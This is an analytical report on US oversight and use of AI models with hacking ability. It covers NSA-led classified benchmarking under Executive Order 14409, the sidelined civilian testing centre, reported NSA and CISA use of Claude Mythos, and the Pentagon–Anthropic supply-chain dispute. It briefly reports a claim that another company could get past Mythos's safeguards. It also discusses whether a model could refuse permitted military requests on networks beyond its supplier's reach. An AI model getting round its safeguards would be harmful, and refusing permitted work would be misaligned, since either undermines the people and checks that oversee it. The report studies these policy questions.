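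Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing. They were the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Their first task was to create a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities".

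The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Read literally, the order has the director determine where the threshold lies. Developers can discuss whether a particular model has crossed it with "the Federal Government", but the order names no agency for that. In practice the distinction may matter little, since an official who sets a secret threshold will greatly influence which models cross it. The Commerce Department, which runs the civilian testing centre, has only a consulting role in section 3, through its standards institute, NIST, and the NSA director is not required to consult it about the threshold.

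The second task was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model, even one still in development, meets the designation. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". This period ends when the partners get access, so the public might wait much longer, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

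The government and the company can then choose the trusted partners together. This partly addresses Schneier and Lie's complaint that a single company was deciding whose systems to defend first, though it gives some of that power to officials whose criteria are also unknown. A designation can also lead to wider defensive use of a model, because Section 2 directs CISA, where appropriate, to help local utilities, community banks, rural hospitals and other critical infrastructure operators obtain covered models, along with state and local governments.

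The order contains no procedure for handling a model that worries the testers. Section 3 doesn't authorise anyone to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit applies only to what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the order doesn't rule out all government control of releases. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, and the order gives a developer no right to appeal its designation.

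Trump had backed away from an earlier version of the order in May. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported on 21 May that the White House was planning a voluntary review of frontier models, and the next day that Trump had called off the order because he feared it would inhibit growth. The signed order keeps the review voluntary, explicitly rules out licensing and opens with criticism of burdensome regulation, which fits the reason Trump gave for the delay.

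### The civilian centre

The Commerce Department created its testing centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name probably follows from a September 2026 order telling departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Older documents and some recent news stories call the centre CAISI.

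Four weeks before the executive order, the centre seemed to be the government's main tester of models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the administration's policy. The agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The centre could therefore examine an unreleased model's full ability, which outside researchers can seldom do.

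On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that this was a pause while agencies carried out the executive order. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

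But the centre still published after June, which rules out a complete halt. NIST (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. Fasano and colleagues record that the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September. GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that had nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

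All three assessments concern Chinese models. The simplest explanation consistent with the news reports is that the centre stopped publishing reviews of American models but kept publishing those of Chinese ones. This is an inference from three documents, and officials may have approved each one separately. Such a policy would suit an administration that wants to show American models in the lead, as the Kimi K3 report does. That report includes some evidence about American models, but its text mostly gives averages for unnamed "most cyber-capable" ones. It shows that the best American models build complete exploits for about half of the Chrome flaws, but it is much less useful for judging how dangerous one company's next release will be.

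The Kimi K3 test also shows what a government can do about a foreign model whose developer has no agreement with it. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by the 27th. The two institutes published their findings on the 23rd, so defenders had a few days' warning before anyone could download a copy. But the testers ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out more than two weeks after the weights, so defenders had no such warning. Executive Order 14409 does not mention open-weight models. Its framework depends on a developer's cooperation, and a Chinese company has little reason to show the NSA an unreleased model.

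The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press of a similar informal arrangement.

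Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, because a better-funded centre might run more tests but publish fewer results.

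### The British institute as public evaluator

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of advanced models since 2023 and publishes comparisons between open and closed ones. Hospitals and software maintainers can use these to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. Readers can also see that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed, because AISI has used similar measures over time and published the results.

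Publishing also lets outsiders challenge the results. AISI and CAISI list the ways in which their simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, so outside security specialists can discount the scores accordingly. These specialists cannot check whether a classified benchmark has the same limitations, though it may well have them.

British reports can replace only part of what the American centre no longer publishes. They give evidence of what models can do, but don't show where the NSA has set its threshold, which models have crossed it, or what the agency then asked the developers to do.

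### What is known of American practice

Little about the voluntary framework is public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about it, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the government had released 132 pages of records. The AI critic Marcus (2026) considered this a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Despite an agreement reached that month, Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

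In June the administration publicly forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model on security grounds. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, call the step unprecedented. This appears to be the episode that the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The directive came less than two weeks after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the order, which left other legal powers in place, but it does mean that the government can still compel a company that takes part in a voluntary framework.

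*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 6 December, reported that such interventions go further than the public knew. According to the article, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone had disclosed and sometimes slows them down, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

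The account names no source or model and doesn't explain what "rejected" means. Officials might have used a legal power, or they might have voiced an objection that a company chose to heed, perhaps to protect government contracts or avoid a formal order. The June case makes the general claim more believable, and it may be one of the "several". None of this establishes how often the NSA delays a release, or whether it does so because a model is good at finding flaws.

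Much of VandeHei's account concerns encryption, a separate subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the civilian centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly said that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

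This research is mathematics and doesn't involve searching code for flaws. Heartbleed was a programmer's mistake in one encryption program, and a patch fixed it because the underlying method was still sound. A mathematical weakness is in the method itself, so even a perfectly written program that uses it is exposed, and the program's owners have to switch to a different method. A model's score on Chrome exploits would be a poor guide to its ability to find such weaknesses. The framework in the executive order is about access to models before release, so it also doesn't cover a request to stop research.

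### The dispute over intelligence-led testing

The main argument for putting the NSA in charge is its expertise. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to handle an encryption crisis. Its headquarters holds highly classified tools for hacking and code-breaking. An agency that follows foreign hackers can judge whether a model would give those hackers something they lack, which is impossible to tell from a benchmark score alone. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who wants the civilian centre to keep publishing, agrees that the NSA's expertise is critical.

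The NSA's expertise justifies involving it more than it justifies sidelining the civilian centre. The centre had access agreements with major developers and ran a joint evaluation with the British on a budget of $10 million. If it lacks staff, the government could give it more money or lend it NSA specialists. Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios in June to let the two agencies work together, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

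One argument for secrecy is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the encryption research, and a foreign intelligence service might use a detailed public report on an unreleased model to choose which company to target. Keeping test questions secret also makes tests scientifically stronger, because developers can't train models on them. This justifies hiding the questions but not necessarily the scores. CAISI uses both private and public benchmarks and has still published results.

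Marcus objects that almost nobody knows what is in the government's framework for evaluating models. The public can't check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently, and a company whose model is held back can't show that a rival got easier treatment. This secrecy matters more if, as the Brennan Center argues, the administration is susceptible to outside interests. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own use for the models it examines. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Budd reads it as leaving that choice to the NSA director.

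Defenders of the order can reply that a voluntary scheme needs fewer protections than a licence because companies can stay out of it. That was a reasonable answer on 2 June, but it is weaker after the action against Anthropic. It is weaker still if VandeHei's account is right, because the label could then be the first step towards a delay that the company can't contest.

Budd objects to the loss of public evidence. He argues that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models, and he cites the centre's work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The Associated Press compares the testing to car safety research, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect because an exploit from a model's test could help a criminal, whereas crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Publishing only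 a score carries much less of that risk. A hospital that updates its scanners twice a year could use the score to decide whether it can safely wait for the next update, without needing to see the exploit.

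## What intelligence and defence agencies are known to do with the models

The NSA and other American agencies also use AI models for their own work. Court rulings and presidential documents show what the government wants from the models and how it has fought with one supplier over the terms. A few officials have discussed the subject publicly, mostly without giving details. Almost every specific claim about an agency using AI to find software flaws comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

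### What officials have said in public

In late August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, Kosiba mentioned many conversations with leading developers but didn't name them. He also didn't say which models the agency uses or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

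In September David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, spoke about using AI to sort data the agency already holds, which is a separate job from searching software for flaws. The NSA collects vast amounts of intercepted communications and signals from radar and weapons systems, and Imbordino hopes AI will help analysts get through material that now takes them days or weeks, Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports. The NSA has also joined Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing advice on adopting AI agents carefully.

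On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into nearly every classified American system in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

An unnamed official then gave the Associated Press a milder version, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) adds that, according to The Economist's defence editor, an official said Warner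 had misunderstood Rudd. By that account, the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a network so that its owner can fix the weaknesses.

The milder account is more believable, because a listener could easily confuse finding a flaw with breaking in through it. But officials also have a reason to reassure people, and outsiders can't check either account. Both accounts support the narrower claim that the model quickly found flaws in classified American systems.

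### What unnamed sources have described

On 19 April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. Over the next four months, Bloomberg, the Financial Times, Reuters and the New York Times described further uses.

| Report in 2026 | Reported use | Who said so | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 19 April | The NSA uses Mythos Preview | Two unnamed people | None; Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA didn't respond |
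| Bloomberg, 30 April | The NSA tests the model on Microsoft software | Unnamed officials | None |
| Financial Times, June | The NSA uses it for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers inside the agency | Unnamed people familiar with the arrangement | None from the NSA or Anthropic |
| Reuters, 6 July | CISA uses it to look for flaws in government code | Three unnamed people | None from CISA or Anthropic |
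| New York Times, August | The NSA tests the defences of US military networks, and the model's ability to find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran | Current and former officials | None |

The first report did not specify how the NSA was using the model. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) said that other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The claim that the NSA was using the model now seems well supported, because Warner's remark and the accounts that corrected it all assume that intelligence agencies had it.

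The Microsoft tests are harder to interpret. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, relays that the NSA compared the model with its existing tools and found it impressively fast and efficient. American and foreign governments both run Microsoft products, so the same scan serves defence and espionage. The officials didn't say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. Whether it knew matters because if the model found flaws that the agency had been keeping secret, another country with a similar model could find them too.

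The Financial Times report is the main evidence of offensive use, but accounts of it differ on how far that use has gone. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) describes the NSA as already using the model for such operations, while Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, says the agency is starting to explore this use. The newspaper's sources didn't know whether the Anthropic engineers were helping with any active operation or only showing staff how to use and adapt the model. They expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that neither the NSA nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed the arrangement.

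The New York Times account from August is more cautious. According to Defense One's summary of it, the NSA is using the model experimentally to evaluate whether it can identify weaknesses in the four countries' networks. Analysts could do that by studying copies of software that those networks run, without accessing a foreign computer, or by probing the networks themselves, but the summary doesn't specify which. Together, the two reports make it likely that the NSA has prepared to use the model for attack, but they don't establish that the agency has broken into anything with the model's help.

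Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with access to Mythos, although the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly already examining the model. By July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was using it to scan government code, one person told Reuters. Two of Reuters' sources spoke of a large number of vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (2026). Reuters could not establish how much code the team had reviewed or how serious the flaws were. This makes "a large number" hard to interpret, especially since a model's unchecked findings can include many false or trivial ones.

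None of these reports says how many flaws an agency has confirmed, how many it has reported to the software's makers, or whether anyone has used one in an operation. Later reports don't necessarily independently confirm earlier ones, since the same few people may have talked to several newspapers.

### The Pentagon's wider use of AI

The military was using Anthropic's models before it had Mythos. An April court order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), states that the Department of War began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, describes a version called Claude Gov as the only language model that anyone had successfully deployed on classified networks by then.

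The military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran, with humans making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Curry mentions an earlier report that Claude was one of them. These statements don't show that anyone used the tools to find software flaws. Almost all the public evidence of that use within the Defense Department is about the NSA, apart from one Axios source who described wider use of Mythos Preview in the department.

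After the department's relationship with Anthropic broke down, it signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services under its contract. Serving them would require a further change to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 3 March. A Pentagon contract with an AI company is therefore not evidence that the NSA uses that company's models, even though the NSA is part of the department.

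### Britain, other allies and China

Britain has been somewhat more open. The NSA's British counterparts have said on the record that they have access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, as Axios noted in April. Their statement does not cover how they use the model.

Other allied governments have obtained such models through companies' own programmes. In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some European governments, according to Curry. Defense One reports that OpenAI has given NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents in an exercise. The exercise shows that people can operate the tools in a controlled setting, but it is weaker evidence that NATO uses them to protect its networks every day.

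There is no similar account of what Chinese agencies do with these models. The Financial Times's sources justified the NSA's work partly by predicting that adversaries would use such models too, which is reasonable, but they did not report having observed it. Chinese agencies could easily use an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 in private. According to Curry, Goldman Sachs bankers with ties to Hong Kong lost access to Mythos under Anthropic's rules because of worries that the Chinese government might gain access through them.

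### Three kinds of access

Defense One points out in its report on Kosiba's speech that "access" to a model can mean several arrangements. The arrangement determines who can see the agency's work and who can stop it.

In the simplest arrangement, the company runs the model as a service, and the agency sends requests to the company's computers or to a cloud the company manages. The company can improve the model for every customer at once, filter suspicious requests and end the service. This suits CISA scanning ordinary government code better than it suits the NSA studying a foreign ministry's software, because the NSA's requests would reveal its target to the company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers as a service in August, after passing through FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud products.

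An agency can instead run its own copy inside a classified network, where the supplier cannot see the work. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in an April filing that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Running a copy requires the agency to have its own computers, and the best chips are scarce. The New York Times reported that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to Congress's agreement.

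The third kind of access is for testing only. A red team may get permission to try a model against its own networks but not to use it for anything else. According to the official cited by The Economist's editor, the NSA's red teams had their authority through Project Glasswing and lost it in June. An agency can lose such permission while the software is still on its machines, because the permission depends on an agreement as well as on the technology.

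Public reports seldom make clear which arrangement an agency has, so it is hard to judge, for instance, whether Anthropic could have noticed or prevented the offensive use that the Financial Times described. Engineers inside the NSA would presumably see some of what its staff were doing, but the sources were unsure how far that work extended.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of these events on the appeals court's later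 opinion.

By mid-February the disagreement was holding up talks on extending the contract, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

In response, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. They ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).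 On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. Parloff, of the legal publication Lawfare, explains that one case went to Judge Rita Lin in California and the other to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked the government's action while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to block the designation before it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains vital AI during a war, and sided with the government. Anthropic could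 therefore keep working with other agencies but couldn't take part in new Pentagon contracts.

The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for insisting on its limits, and had also misread the law and skipped required procedures. She called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). She delayed the ruling's effect for seven days so that the Justice Department could appeal.

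On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Those restrictions are narrower than the ban on all business that Lin considered.

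The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. Lin thought the government's evidence for its sweeping measures was thin, while the D.C. Circuit gave the Secretary wide discretion over what the military buys. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court also held that he had not exceeded constitutional limits, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of unconstitutional retaliation in the same dispute.

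On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast. The Pentagon's restrictions under the 2018 law stand unless the court changes the September decision.

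The NSA reportedly obtained an exception. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, writes that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the agency. The contract then under negotiation reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" language. The White House hoped to use it as a template for agreements with other companies.

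This exception weakens the government's case, because a department that regards a supplier as dangerous would not normally want its software on the country's most sensitive networks. But the department could reply that testing a model under close supervision is less risky than building it into the systems that troops depend on in battle.

### How an export control interrupted the NSA's access

In June parts of the NSA did lose access to a model, because of the government's own action. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it would need a licence to supply its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could get past Mythos's safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.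 Lutnick's directive led to the shutdown that seemed to conflict with Executive Order 14409's promise of voluntary testing.

Although the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, Anthropic cut off every customer that night. It said it had to in order to be sure of complying, and called the matter a misunderstanding. A week later some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, one person told Defense One. A second person thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The public accounts don't make clear why there was a week's delay, or whether Anthropic switched something off or NSA managers told their staff to stop.

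More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, including people at Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the restriction. In a letter reported by SecurityWeek, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the restriction did little to keep such abilities from foreign attackers and took a useful tool from defenders. Many of the signatories used AI models for security work, so they had an interest in the decision. The administration lifted the restrictions around the beginning of July.

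Losing the tool for even two weeks is a problem for an agency in the middle of a long security test. A different model may miss flaws that the first would have found, and staff have to learn how it behaves and check its results afresh. A copy on the agency's own machines would keep working if the company shut down its service, but it would not protect the agency against an order from another part of the government to stop using it.

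### The June directive on rapid adoption

On 5 June, a week before the export letter, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in defence and intelligence, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

The directive tells intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It encourages them to buy from a range of suppliers to avoid depending on one, according to Defense One's summary. It also aims to protect advanced models and their data centres from foreign theft and manipulation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

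Under another provision, agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring highlights this provision in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), and expects the directive's principles to become requirements in government contracts. The provision partly conflicts with the aim of having many suppliers, because only a few companies make the most capable models and each one the government drops leaves it more dependent on the others. The threat of termination also gives companies a reason to accept terms they might otherwise resist.

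EPIC, a privacy group, is more critical in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It thinks the directive acknowledges constitutional rights and privacy law only in words. Kosiba responded to such concerns by saying that a person will always have to "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law, which describes a check by the agency's own staff.

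Within three weeks of the directive, a Commerce Department decision had left NSA analysts without a model that another presidential document had urged agencies to obtain quickly. The export dispute came too soon after the directive to be a fair test of it, but it does show that a government decision can prevent access "without delay" even when buyers and sellers are willing.

### Who decides the permitted uses

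A company that supplies an AI model to an agency has more control over how it is used than the seller of an ordinary tool. The company can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests and, if it runs the service itself, monitor what the agency does. The agency and the company may then disagree about who should make the final decision on how the model is used.

The Pentagon holds that the law already sets the limits and that a private company should not add its own. Defence officials told Axios that Anthropic's stance proved they couldn't trust it to be there when the military needed it. A commander who discovers during an operation that the model won't do something has no time to renegotiate. Two of the appeals judges expressed related doubts at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge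 Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic answers that its limits are few and that the Pentagon knew about them in advance. Amodei has argued that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values rather than defend them. The company also told the appeals court that it can't interfere with a deployed model and that the Pentagon can test each model before using it.

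The lack of a kill switch is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic might turn the model off during a war. It is a weaker answer to the judges' concern, because a model trained to refuse some requests could still refuse them on a network that the company can't reach. Testing would reveal some of those refusals, but nobody can test every situation. This may have been a small problem in practice, since according to thezvi, nobody had claimed that Claude refused a military request it should have accepted.

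Anthropic's limits are also weak if the company can't see what happens on a classified network, because it then can't tell whether the customer is keeping to the contract. Enforcement would depend on the agency's own lawyers and inspectors. A company-run service would give the supplier more power to enforce its terms, but it would also let the supplier see and interrupt secret work, which the Pentagon says it fears.

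OpenAI's amended contract says that the department shall not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it mentions deliberate tracking and monitoring. An agency that picked up Americans' messages while spying on foreigners could argue that it had done neither. The NSA's contract with Anthropic reportedly bars the model from processing Americans' data at all, which seems stricter, although the full text isn't public.

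The two limits that Anthropic publicly fought over, on surveillance and weapons, do not cover finding flaws in software or breaking into foreign networks. The company could therefore refuse "any lawful use" and still, if the Financial Times is right, send engineers to help the NSA prepare for offensive work. Whether an agency may use a model to attack foreign computers depends on contract terms that are mostly secret.

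Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, says that such contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Unlike a law, which would apply to every supplier, a contract binds only its signatories, so when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the department could look for other companies that would accept them.

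## Deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

An agency that finds a zero-day has to decide whether to tell the software's maker. American agencies are supposed to decide jointly through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is a department's stake in the outcome. The process dates from a time when agencies handled a modest number of flaws each year and other people seldom found the same ones, but those conditions may no longer hold because of AI.

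### From a secret policy to a public charter

The U.S. government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified. The founding policy, later released as *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), covered flaws that agencies or their contractors discovered or that companies or foreign allies passed on. Agencies failed to follow it for about three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalls in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and did so internally instead of bringing them to the National Security Council.

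The public learned of the process in 2014 because of Heartbleed. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this. To support its denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process, which it called "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

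In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Some exploited products from Juniper and Fortinet. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* notes that American companies and critical infrastructure use these products for protection. In May 2017 attackers used one of the leaked exploits to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in hospitals and businesses around the world even though a fix was already available. That November the White House published a charter for the process, a decision The Washington Times (2017) linked to growing concern about hoarded exploits and the loss of the tools.

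The leak matters for any judgement about keeping flaws, because a rival can steal a secret flaw as well as discover it.

### What the 2017 charter requires

The process applies when a government agency learns of a vulnerability that is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency describes the flaw to the process's secretariat, the NSA, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five business days to respond if the decision would affect their work.

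If the agencies can't agree, the Equities Review Board decides by majority vote. Its members come from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, and from the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. An agency that loses the vote can contest the decision through the National Security Council's procedure for settling disputes between departments.

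If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to tell the maker. The board reconsiders any decision to keep a flaw every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw it has kept, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. Zero Day also describes intermediate options, in which the board informs only selected organisations, limits how agencies use the flaw, or lets the maker know by unspecified "indirect means".

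The charter sorts the board's criteria into four groups: defence; intelligence and law enforcement; commercial relations; and international partnerships. For the booking program, the board would ask how many American offices run it, how much harm a leaked guest list could do, how likely an adversary is to find the missing check, and whether customers would install a fix. It would also ask what the NSA learns from the Russian guest lists and whether it could learn the same things another way. The board would then consider how the program's maker and allied governments might react if they discovered that the US government had known about the flaw.

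The charter doesn't assign weights to these answers. Its default is to disclose a flaw in the public interest unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for the risk. Microsoft may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but it struggles to count the medical devices and banking machines in which other companies have embedded it, and a government board would presumably know less than Microsoft.

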